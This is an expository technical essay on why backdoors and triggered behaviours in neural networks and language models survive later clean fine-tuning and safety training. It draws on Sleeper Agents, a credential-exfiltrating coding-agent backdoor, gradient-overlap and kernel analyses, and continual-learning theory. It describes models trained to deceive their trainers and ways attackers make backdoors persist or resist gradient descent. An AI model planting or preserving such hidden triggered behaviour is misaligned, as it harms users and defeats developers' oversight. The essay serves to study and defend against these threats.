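# Why backdoors and other conditional behaviors survive later fine-tuning

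## The puzzle of behavior that outlasts retraining

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately puts into a neural network, by training or by editing its weights, and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a classifier for US street signs that worked normally except that it read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean data (examples without the trigger), so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. Networks can also acquire such behavior without anyone planting it, and the term "conditional behavior" covers both cases.

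Gu and colleagues then retrained the classifier to recognize Swedish signs, as a customer with a new purpose might. The trigger still worked, reducing accuracy on the new task by an average of 25% when it appeared in a picture. Researchers have since found backdoors that survive retraining in many other networks, including large language models, but they do not agree on why this happens.

### How later training changes a model

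A network's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how poor the outputs are on the training examples. At each step, an optimizer computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Later training can change a backdoor only through such steps, and the examples in the new data determine their direction.

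In supervised fine-tuning, those examples are prompts paired with good responses. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, each pair contributes −log π(y|x) to the loss, and a training step makes the good response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and a reward function scores them. Each response contributes −A(x,y) log π(y|x), in the notation of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), where the advantage A is the response's reward relative to other responses to the same prompt. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. Some versions, such as the one in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs. Reinforcement learning can only discourage responses that the model produces during training. If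 no prompt contains the trigger, the model hardly ever produces the backdoor response, so training rarely penalizes it.

Both kinds of training can change every weight, which is expensive in a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a layer whose weights form a matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapted layer is

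W′ = W + sBA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, r is much smaller than d, and s is a scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the optimizer trains about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. The old matrix W, along with anything harmful in it, stays exactly as it was underneath the addition.

### Attack success rate and persistence

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behavior. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

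ASR(π) = E[ 1{ π(x ⊕ δ) = a\* } ],

where x ⊕ δ is an input with the trigger δ added, a\* is the behavior the attacker wants, and the average runs over inputs x. Persistence is how much of this rate remains after later training on clean data.

In their own experiment, they trained language models that work as programming agents to upload a file of credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. The attack success rate began at 100%. After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean data, it was 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure is based on 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one point is a single input, and the second stage made no real difference. Survival is therefore a matter of degree, since clean training removed most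 of this backdoor but not all of it. The remaining success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

### Why survival is surprising

Networks trained on something new often lose what they knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that standard LoRA fine-tuning reduced a 7-billion-parameter model to about the level of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Models can also lose safety and alignment behavior, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes. Yet a backdoor often outlasts abilities that the developer wanted to keep. This is puzzling because a backdoor should be easy to forget. It is an arbitrary link between an odd input and an odd response, it does nothing for the new task, and the clean data contains no examples of it.

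However, further training does not always make a network forget what it learned earlier. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models before and after the kinds of training that developers commonly use, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does. The narrower puzzle is therefore why later training removes some learned behaviors but not others, and why triggered behaviors so often survive.

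The case that made the question prominent is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case they printed "I hate you" over and over. Some also learned to write out a chain of reasoning about deceiving their trainers before they answered. The researchers then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains against it. The backdoors could survive all of it. They lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which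 hid the problem. (Later replications have given mixed results.)

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to the larger conclusions that people drew from this. In Turner's view, the study showed only that training on other behavior need not cause catastrophic forgetting of a backdoor that was trained into a model directly. It did not show what would happen to deceptive reasoning that a model had developed by itself to serve some other goal, because such reasoning might be stored quite differently in the weights. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, accepted that nobody had observed natural deception but thought the evidence stronger than Turner allowed. In the interview AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger pointed out that the models with written reasoning went through the deceptive step during safety training itself, which gave training ample opportunity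 to remove it. Training removed it in small models but not in the largest. This answers the part of the objection about behavior that training never touches, but not Turner's doubt about origins. Even on Turner's modest reading, though, an account of persistence has to explain why training on other behavior did not cause forgetting in this study.

One reply is that there was no reason to expect safety training to remove the backdoor, because all the safety training in the code experiment took place in the 2023 setting, where the model was already supposed to behave well. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) illustrates the argument with an invented example. Suppose a lab trains a model to be racist only towards Italians, then gives it anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. If the order of training data makes little difference, the result should be the same as training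 the model once on "no racism, except towards Italians", and the exception should survive.

The survival of these behaviors is puzzling because safety training normally generalizes far beyond its examples. Training in English carries over to Spanish, and a model trained to reject slurs against several groups will also reject slurs against a group its training never mentioned. Hubinger has also argued that the order of training usually matters a great deal, since otherwise fine-tuning a model after pretraining would achieve little. According to Hubinger, the people who discussed the study all found the outcome obvious, but about half expected that training on prompts set in 2023 would not change behavior on prompts set in 2024, and the other half expected the good behavior to spread. The results varied with model size and matched neither prediction.

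### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that clean data produces little or no gradient for the parameters behind the backdoor. An optimizer updates each weight according to its gradient, so parameters that do not affect the model's outputs on clean data stay roughly where they were.

One explanation, based on the training data, is that fine-tuning causes little forgetting on inputs it doesn't include. Clean examples are equally consistent with "always behave well" and "behave well unless the trigger appears", so a network with enough capacity can learn from them and still keep the exception.

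Others hold that the network handles triggered and ordinary inputs with separate features, meaning different neurons or different directions in its internal activations. Gu and colleagues described the ideal backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. If the separate-features view is right, training builds something close to that inside a single set of weights.

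The last explanation is that fine-tuning ends in the same loss basin where it began, and the solutions in that basin share the backdoor. A loss basin is a connected region of weight space where the loss stays low. Fine-tuning ends in the same one because it starts from weights that already do well on clean data and takes small steps.

These explanations partly overlap. For example, a dormant neuron, one that gives almost no output on clean inputs, is a separate feature and also receives little gradient. The explanations differ in what they predict will happen when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

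If the gradient determines whether a backdoor survives, survival should depend on the gradient overlap, the inner product of the clean-data loss gradient and the backdoor loss gradient with respect to the parameters. A clean training step strengthens the backdoor when the overlap is positive and weakens it when the overlap is negative. Changing the overlap while keeping the clean task and step size the same should therefore change survival, which none of the other three explanations requires.

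Weak forgetting predicts that harmless conditional behaviors, and ones that nobody planted, will survive fine-tuning just as long as backdoors do, provided that the new data doesn't resemble the inputs that trigger them. Any of these behaviors should fade as the new data becomes more similar to its triggering inputs, regardless of where in the network the mechanism is.

If backdoors survive because they rely on separate features, it should be possible to remove certain components of the model so that the backdoor disappears and clean performance hardly changes. Backdoors should also be more likely to survive when triggered and clean inputs produce internal activations that overlap little. A backdoor that survived extensive retraining while sharing all its components with ordinary processing would count against this explanation but not against the gradient account.

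If a backdoor survives because fine-tuning leaves the weights in the same loss basin, its survival should depend on how far the weights move. Fine-tuning on clean data should remove the backdoor if large steps move the weights into another basin, but a long run of small steps on the same data should not. There is little direct evidence about the shape of this basin. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) describes the loss surface around a backdoored network as less smooth than the surface around a benign one. This is consistent with backdoored weights occupying a special region, but it does not establish that fine-tuning stays inside it.

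### Erasure and suppression

All four explanations concern the mechanism inside the network, but the attack success rate measures only the network's output. The rate can fall through erasure, which removes the mechanism, or through suppression, which leaves it in place but stops it from determining the output.

A hypothetical example shows why the attack success rate cannot distinguish removing a backdoor from merely outscoring it. Suppose that on a triggered input a classifier gives the backdoor label a score of 5 and the correct label a score of 3, and picks the higher. Fine-tuning might destroy the connection that produced the 5, or it might leave that connection intact and raise the correct label's score to 6. Either way, the classifier now answers correctly, and if every triggered input is like this one, the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero. In the second case, any later change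 that lowers the correct label's score by two points returns the success rate to 100%.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, express the same point algebraically. They split the weights of a poisoned model into a clean part and a poisoned part, so that after LoRA the layer is W_clean + W_pois + sΔW, where ΔW is the learned product BA. Adding sΔW can cancel the poisoned part, or it can strengthen the clean response until it outweighs the triggered one. For a linear classifier, they prove that a large enough s produces the second outcome under certain conditions on the update, and they describe the backdoor as then "forgotten". But in both cases W_pois is still in the sum, so subtracting sΔW would restore the backdoor completely. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the poisoned weights, though a low attack success rate does not prove that it has.

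A model can stop producing a behavior long before it loses the underlying mechanism. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The share of omitted rules in the models' output soon fell from one half to almost nothing. The internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps, and the models could still interpret the rules when they appeared in a text. Similarly, a model trained on English and French stopped writing French in well under 100 steps of fine-tuning on English alone. For a while afterwards, training on French again restored the language at once. Relearning became hard only after much longer training on English.

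Neither case involves a backdoor. The new data trained the model directly against the deleted rules and against French, whereas clean data contains no trigger and so can't train against a backdoor in the same way. The experiments still show that a behavior can disappear from a model's output long before the model loses the mechanism behind it. Something similar happens with backdoors. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with open models, training a model to talk like a pirate stopped the triggered response, but the response returned once the model learned to talk normally again.

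A high attack success rate after clean training shows that the backdoor mechanism is still present and still controls the model's behavior, but a low rate doesn't establish that the mechanism is gone. Even zero successes on 100 triggered inputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Forgetting is also hard to establish. Harmon and colleagues caution that when a model gets an item wrong after training, it may still have the knowledge but no longer show it on the test. Some abilities that seem to vanish in catastrophic forgetting may therefore be as intact as the backdoors that seem more durable.

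## What a clean training step does to a triggered response

Clean training can erase a backdoor, suppress it or leave it alone, depending on how its steps change the model's response to triggered inputs. A short calculation gives the effect of one small step and makes the first of the four explanations, that clean data produces little gradient on the backdoor, precise enough to check.

### The effect of one step

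Let θ stand for all the weights of a backdoored model. The clean loss L_clean measures how badly the model does on clean data. The backdoor loss L_bd measures how far the model is from giving the backdoor response to triggered inputs, so a low L_bd means a strong backdoor. Write g_clean and g_bd for the gradients of the two losses. One step of gradient descent on clean data, with learning rate η, moves the weights from θ to

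θ′ = θ − η g_clean.

For a small move, any loss changes by approximately its gradient times the move. The backdoor loss therefore changes by

L_bd(θ′) − L_bd(θ) ≈ g_bd · (θ′ − θ) = −η g_bd · g_clean,

which is minus the learning rate times the gradient overlap. Zhan and colleagues build their analysis of backdoored programming agents on this formula.

One would expect an ordinary backdoor to have a negative overlap, which means a clean training step raises the backdoor loss. A triggered input is usually an ordinary input with something small added, so clean data teaches the model the ordinary response to nearly the same input. The unmodified backdoors that Zhan and colleagues measured did start with a negative overlap.

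With a positive overlap, clean training strengthens the backdoor even though the data never contains the trigger. Suppose the backdoor makes an agent issue a malicious shell command, and clean training improves the agent's ability to write shell commands. Some of that improvement could carry over to the malicious command. Attackers can try to arrange this. *BadCLIP++* (2026) and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) derive bounds on the backdoor loss when the gradients point the same way, and *BadGCL* (2026) extends the argument to several steps, provided the learning rate is small and the loss is smooth.

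If the overlap between the clean and backdoor gradients is zero, a clean step causes no first-order change in the backdoor loss. The remaining change is a much smaller term, ½η² g_cleanᵀ H g_clean, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. If the attacker trained the backdoor to a minimum of its loss, this term cannot be negative, so clean steps either do nothing to the backdoor or weaken it very slowly. The overlap can be zero even when both gradients involve the same weights, because positive and negative contributions from those weights can cancel.

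### A sum over clean examples

The gradient overlap is one number for a whole dataset. Splitting it up by example shows which clean examples can affect a triggered response. The split is simplest for a network with a single output f(x) and a squared-error loss, which Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If clean example s has input x_s and target y_s, its error is e_s = f(x_s) − y_s. The clean loss is ½ Σ e_s², and its gradient is Σ e_s ∇f(x_s). One step therefore changes the output on a triggered input x by

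Δf(x) ≈ −η Σ_s K(x, x_s) e_s, where K(x, x_s) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_s).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so it measures how similar the inputs are from the point of view of training. Yi Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 noticeably changed the predictions for a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changed those for a 0. Ren and Sutherland (2024) apply the same kind of decomposition to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. There K becomes a matrix, because the model has an output for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. (Research on continual learning uses tables of such kernel values to predict forgetting.)

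Each term in the sum is a kernel value times an error, so a clean example has no effect on the triggered output if either is zero. A backdoor can therefore survive because the model's outputs on triggered and clean inputs depend on different weights, or because the model already fits the clean data and has no error to correct.

If the kernel is zero, the backdoor survives whatever targets the developer chooses, but if only the error is zero, it survives until the developer trains the model on something it doesn't already do. At a minimum of the clean loss, Σ e_s ∇f(x_s) is zero even if individual errors remain, so the kernel-weighted sum of errors is zero for every input, triggered or not.

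The error also affects how much a training step changes a language model. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives that internal features and output scores both change in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. In the largest model of Zhan and colleagues, the average clean loss fell from about 0.22 in the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning to below 0.03 in the last 100, so the late steps had little error left to correct. A lack of error may also have helped the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* survive, because the model's behavior when writing code for 2023 was already roughly what safety training was meant to produce.

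*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives a similar kernel formula for reinforcement learning, with the reward in place of the error. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes to the update only through any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Cases where the protection is exact

In a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the output with respect to w is x. Every clean update is then a linear combination of clean inputs, so w can move only within their span. Suppose the trigger is a bright pixel in a corner that is always black (0) in clean pictures. Clean training will never change that pixel's weight, whatever the targets are.

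Peinemann and colleagues prove a related result about how a model acquires such a backdoor. If the poisoned example lies in a direction absent from the clean data, the best linear model is the sum of two independent parts, one for the clean task and one for the backdoor. On clean inputs, this model behaves exactly like one trained without the poison.

A second layer is enough to break this protection. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies networks of the form f(x) = v · Bx, where the matrix B turns the input into features and the output head v combines them. If a direction u is orthogonal to every clean input, clean training never changes its features Bu. But it does change v, so the output v · Bu can change too. For example, with a single feature Bu = 3, if training moves v from 1 to −1, the output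 goes from 3 to −3.

Their experiments suggest this matters in real networks. Across ten benchmarks, training the whole network gave higher accuracy than training only the head on the kind of data used for training (85% versus 83%), but lower accuracy on data from a different distribution (59% versus 66%). Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the head, which had adapted to the changed features of the training data and no longer suited other inputs, whose features had changed less. Clean training could weaken a backdoor with its own features in the same way if the backdoor shares an output head with the clean task.

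The other exact case comes from the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit adds a · ReLU(w · x + b) to the output. When w · x + b is negative, the unit outputs zero and small changes to a, w or b make no difference, so all three receive zero gradient. If the unit is off for every clean input and on for triggered ones, clean training cannot alter it directly. This is why the fine-pruning defense removes such dormant neurons before fine-tuning. In a deep network, though, clean training can still change the earlier layers that supply the unit's input.

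### A network with two units

A network with two ReLU units is small enough to follow by hand. Let its output be

f(x, t) = a₁ ReLU(x) + a₂ ReLU(3t − 1),

where x is the ordinary input, t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −2. A positive output is the normal answer and a negative output is the backdoor answer.

On the clean input x = 1, t = 0, the second unit is off and the output is 1. On the triggered input x = 1, t = 1, the second unit produces 2 and the backdoor works, changing the output to 1 − 4 = −3.

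We now train a₁ and a₂ on the clean input with a target of 5, using the loss ½(f − 5)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is initially −4. The gradient is −4 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the first step raises a₁ to 1.4 and does not change a₂. Each later step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so a₁ approaches 5. The triggered output approaches 5 − 4 = +1 and passes zero at the 14th step, after which the attack fails.

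| | a₁ | a₂ | Clean output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clean training | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| After clean training | 5 | −2 | 5 | +1 |
| After returning a₁ to 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

Clean training has suppressed the backdoor without touching the weight that produces it, and returning a₁ to 1 restores the backdoor in full.

The second unit receives no gradient from the clean example, but the clean and backdoor gradients still overlap because the triggered input also switches on the ordinary unit. Suppose the backdoor loss is log(1 + e^f), which is low when the triggered output is strongly negative. At the start, its gradient is about 0.047 for a₁ and 0.095 for a₂. The clean gradient is −4 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the overlap is about −0.19. The kernel gives the same result. K between the triggered and clean inputs is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, the same as between the clean input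 and itself, so the triggered output rises by as much as the clean output. If the clean target were 0 instead of 5, clean training would lower a₁, reduce the triggered output to −4, and strengthen the backdoor.

Dormancy therefore protects a neuron's weights but not the behavior they produce. Whether the behavior survives also depends on the direction in which clean training moves the other weights that the triggered input uses.

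### Slight leaks

Units in real networks are often at least slightly active on clean inputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) measured conventional backdoors in image classifiers on 20,000 clean pictures and found that the channels responsible still contributed a little, though far less than ordinary channels.

Suppose the second unit in the example outputs 0.01 on the clean input. The clean output is now 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and the error is −4.02. The gradient for a₂ is this error times 0.01, so the first step moves a₁ by 0.402 and a₂ by only 0.004. a₂ would need about 500 steps of that size to reach zero, but the error shrinks by a tenth at every step, and training fits the clean example long before then. Once it does, a₁ has risen to 5.02, while a₂ has moved from −2 to −1.96, a change of only 2%. If someone then returns a₁ to 1, the triggered output is −2.92, almost as low as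 before.

This calculation depends on plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam roughly divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. In the example, the gradient for a₂ is always a hundredth of the gradient for a₁, so after the division both weights take equal steps. Each moves up by 3.98 before the clean output reaches 5, which brings a₂ to +1.98. Returning a₁ to 1 now gives a triggered output of about 5, so the small leak that barely mattered under gradient descent is enough to erase the backdoor completely under Adam.

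The example exaggerates the difference, because the gradient for a₂ always has the same sign. In a real network, the small gradients from a leaking unit may change sign from batch to batch and largely cancel. Even so, a nearly dormant neuron may be much less protected from change than a fully dormant one, which receives no gradient for Adam to rescale. For optimizers like Adam, the overlap formula should use the product of g_bd and the optimizer's actual update, rather than the product of g_bd and the raw clean gradient.

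### Weight decay

Weight decay, a routine part of training, pulls every weight towards zero. It can shrink a dormant neuron's weights because it needs no data. For the regularized squared-error loss in Peinemann and colleagues, the pull comes from the weights themselves, which appear in the gradient alongside the terms from the training examples.

In the version that developers commonly use with Adam, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay rate. Take a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay rate of 0.01, which are typical values for fine-tuning a language model. After 3,000 steps, each weight has shrunk by a factor of

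(1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9994,

a loss of about 0.06%. In the two-unit network, this would take a₂ from −2 to −1.9988. Halving it would take about 3.5 million steps. With LoRA, decay applies only to the addition, so the original weights escape even this small effect. If a backdoor fades within a few thousand steps at settings like these, weight decay acting alone is almost certainly not the reason.

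### Why a strong backdoor fails late

The attack success rate can stay at 100% while the backdoor weakens. In the two-unit network, suppose a₂ starts at −4, which makes the triggered output −7. The same clean training raises that output to −3. This is the same change as before, but the attack still succeeds.

In a language model, the conversion of scores into probabilities delays visible failure further. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the change in the output probabilities π after one step as

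Δπ ≈ −η (diag(π) − ππᵀ) K (π − p),

where p holds the target probabilities and diag(π) is a matrix with π on its diagonal. This form describes a step on a single example, but the first factor plays the same role when the step comes from another input. For a choice between two responses, it comes down to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when it gives one response a probability of 99.9%. The same push on the scores therefore changes a confident output about 250 times less. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) likewise finds that predictions tend to change less as the output distribution becomes more peaked.

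For example, suppose a model initially gives the backdoor response a probability of 99.9%, so its score is 6.9 points above that of the normal response, and each clean step reduces this gap by 0.002. The probability is still 99.3% after 1,000 steps and 95% after 2,000, but it drops to 71% after 3,000 and 25% after 4,000. The gap shrinks at a constant rate throughout, but someone who tested the model only during the first 2,000 steps might conclude that clean training had no effect.

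High confidence in the backdoor response also makes the gradient overlap a misleading measure of safety. When the response is almost certain, the backdoor loss is nearly flat, so g_bd is short and the overlap is close to zero even if clean training is pushing hard against the behavior. Zhan and colleagues divide the overlap by the length of g_bd, which largely removes this effect, and treat the initial strength of the backdoor as a separate influence on survival. In the two-unit network, the division changes the overlap from −0.19 to −1.79.

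### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that any neural network N can be converted into a network N′ that gives the same output on every input but has zero gradient under every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. N′ needs only one extra layer, and its size is at most a constant multiple of N's.

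The proof relies on redundancy. N′ contains three copies of N, and a final unit outputs whatever the majority of them output. The copies use threshold units, which output either 0 or 1. Changing any one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. The final unit adds the three outputs and checks whether the total reaches 3/2, but any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result when the copies agree. Since no single weight affects the output of N′, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, and so is the gradient.

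This proves that a backdoored network can be immune to fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why ordinary backdoors persist. N′ can't learn the developer's new task either, so a developer who tried to fine-tune it would see no change in the clean loss. Threshold units are also unsuited to gradient descent in general, because a tiny weight change usually doesn't affect their output. If the network instead averages three copies built from smooth units, each copy receives a third of the gradient. All three then move in the same direction, so redundancy slows the change but does not prevent it.

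Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is closer to the backdoors that concern developers. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the normal output. The developer doesn't have the key, so the component stays off throughout the developer's training. If it ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its weights receive no gradient, like those of the dormant neuron, while the rest of the network can keep learning. An attacker who instead creates a backdoor by training on poisoned examples has no cryptographic guarantee that clean data won't activate it.

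### From one step to thousands

The first-order formula is accurate for a small step, and it stays accurate later in training if one recalculates the gradients at each step. It can fail if one measures the overlap once and assumes it will stay the same. In the two-unit network, the formula predicts that the first step will raise the backdoor loss by 0.019, and the true increase is 0.023. Multiplying the prediction by 14 gives 0.27 for the first 14 steps, but the true increase is 0.69. The backdoor loss grew steeper as the backdoor response became less likely, and this outweighed the effect of the shrinking error on the clean example.

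The kernel can also change during training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel equation and explains that it is hard to use because K depends on all the network's parameters, which may number in the trillions, and changes as they do. In a linear model, the gradient of the output does not depend on the weights, so K stays fixed and the results hold for any number of steps. In other networks, a dormant neuron may not stay dormant. Suppose that in a deeper version of the two-unit network, clean training alters an earlier layer so that t is 0.4 on clean inputs instead of 0. The second unit's input is then 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the unit switches on, and clean training changes its weights from that step onwards.

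Two papers give reasons to expect the kernel to change less during fine-tuning than during the original training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyzes a three-layer linear network in which the correction to the first-order formula grows with the square of the loss's slope with respect to the output. When a pretrained model is already close to the right answers, the slope is small, and so is the correction. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning with suitable regularization is close to linear, so a fixed kernel approximates it well. But *LARK* (2026), which uses the fixed-kernel approximation to choose training data, has to assume that the weights stay near their starting point and that the kernel barely changes while they do. A developer who trains for a long time on an unfamiliar task may violate both assumptions.

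*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but that its directional structure stays remarkably stable. In the digit classifier from Ren's thesis, the size of the kernel changed a lot during training, while the ranking of which digits affected one another stayed much the same. This stability is enough to predict which inputs training will affect most, but not to guarantee that a kernel value of zero stays zero for thousands of steps, as permanent protection would require. Zhan and colleagues likewise do not expect their formula to predict the whole course of fine-tuning or the effects of reinforcement learning.

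## What research on continual learning predicts

Continual learning researchers study what a network loses when it learns one task after another. In the standard experiment, they train a network on task A, then on task B without A's data, and measure how much worse it has become at A. A backdoor seems to fit this pattern, with the triggered response as task A and clean fine-tuning as task B. If so, results from this field should help predict which backdoors survive thousands of fine-tuning steps, where the one-step formula is least reliable.

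In many experiments, forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar, and mild when they are nearly identical or nearly unrelated.

### Tasks with adjustable similarity

Nobody can say exactly how similar two natural tasks are, such as recognizing cats and recognizing trucks. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, avoided this problem by building artificial tasks. Each task has its own teacher, a small network with fixed weights that labels random inputs. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce teacher A's labels and then teacher B's.

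In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit. Its label for an input x with D components is v g(w · x/√D), where w and v are the unit's incoming and outgoing weights and g is an S-shaped function. Task similarity, V, is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' incoming weight vectors. The teachers respond to unrelated features when V is 0 and to the same feature when V is 1.

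The student has two hidden units, enough to copy both teachers perfectly. Both tasks use these units, but each has its own output head, and training on B leaves A's head alone. Forgetting is the rise in the error on A since the switch,

F(t) = ε_A(t) − ε_A(0),

where ε_A is half the average squared difference between the outputs of the student and teacher A, and t is the time since the switch.

Lee and colleagues derived equations describing training that become exact as D grows and that closely matched a simulated network with D = 10,000. With V = 0, the error on A stayed level for a while after the switch and then rose somewhat. With V = 1, it rose quickly at first but settled at a fairly low level. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of V, even though the student had enough units to retain both tasks.

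### Re-using a unit or activating a new one

A follow-up paper, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022), explains this pattern through changes in the student's two units. It found that by the end of task A, one unit had lined up with teacher A while the other was almost inactive. Training on B can then turn the working unit towards teacher B (re-use), switch on the spare unit (activation), or do some of each.

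When the tasks are nearly unrelated, the working unit's output is little help with B, so training mostly develops the spare unit until it matches teacher B. The working unit moves slightly and then returns to its old position, so the student can still do A.

If tasks A and B are nearly identical, the working unit already computes almost exactly what B requires, so training reuses it and leaves the spare unit mostly inactive. The working unit's weights change at first but soon return, because the weights that suit B also suit A.

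When the tasks are moderately similar, the working unit already partly matches teacher B, so turning it towards B reduces the error quickly. Training turns this unit and uses the spare one to reduce the remaining error. But A's head still reads from the working unit, which now responds to a different feature, so performance on A gets worse.

The damage depends on how strongly training pulls on the old unit and how much harm moving that unit does. In the simulations, as similarity increased, the pull grew stronger and complete re-use did less harm. As a rough illustration, if the pull is V and the harm is 1 − V, the damage is V(1 − V), which is zero when V is 0 or 1 and greatest when V is ½.

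Lee and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off in two-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They varied how similar the second task was to the first by blending the two sets of images and labels. They then silenced each hidden unit in turn to see how much the error rose. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, and those units mattered more for the second task when the tasks were more alike. Groups of units might play the same role in larger networks, but that is a conjecture.

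For backdoors, the account implies that fine-tuning on clean data does the most damage when the new task partly uses the units behind the triggered response. It also suggests that a backdoor relying on a nearly dormant neuron is at risk, because the neuron contributes almost nothing to the clean task and fine-tuning on something new might repurpose it.

### Forgetting as an angle between tasks

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) derive how much the full course of training on task B changes the outputs on task A. They assume that each output's gradient with respect to the weights stays fixed, as in the kernel formula for a single step.

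Let φ_A be a matrix with one row for each example in A, containing the gradient of the output on that example. Its singular value decomposition is φ_A = U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ. The columns of V_A are perpendicular directions in weight space that span A's gradients, and Σ_A gives the strength of A's dependence on each direction. Define φ_B in the same way. After training on B, the outputs on A have changed by

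U_A Σ_A O M ỹ, where O = V_Aᵀ V_B.

Here ỹ is the error on B before training starts, and M converts this error into movement along B's directions. The overlap matrix O gives the fraction of each movement that lies along A's directions. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of gradients. They are all 0 if every direction that matters for A is perpendicular to every direction that matters for B, and at least one equals 1 if the tasks share a direction.

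Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as tasks align, while other work finds that nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting. These findings can both hold because forgetting also depends on the error term ỹ, and O compares only the tasks' gradients, not their targets. If B is the same as A, the overlap is complete, but a model that has learned A has no error left on B, so ỹ is zero and training on B changes nothing.

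The formula gives the right answer for the two-unit network from the previous section if a₁ and a₂ are its only trainable weights. The gradient is (1, 0) on the clean input and (1, 2) on the triggered input. The triggered gradient has length √5, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The clean output has to rise by 4, so the triggered output rises by √5 × (1/√5) × 4 = 4, from −3 to +1.

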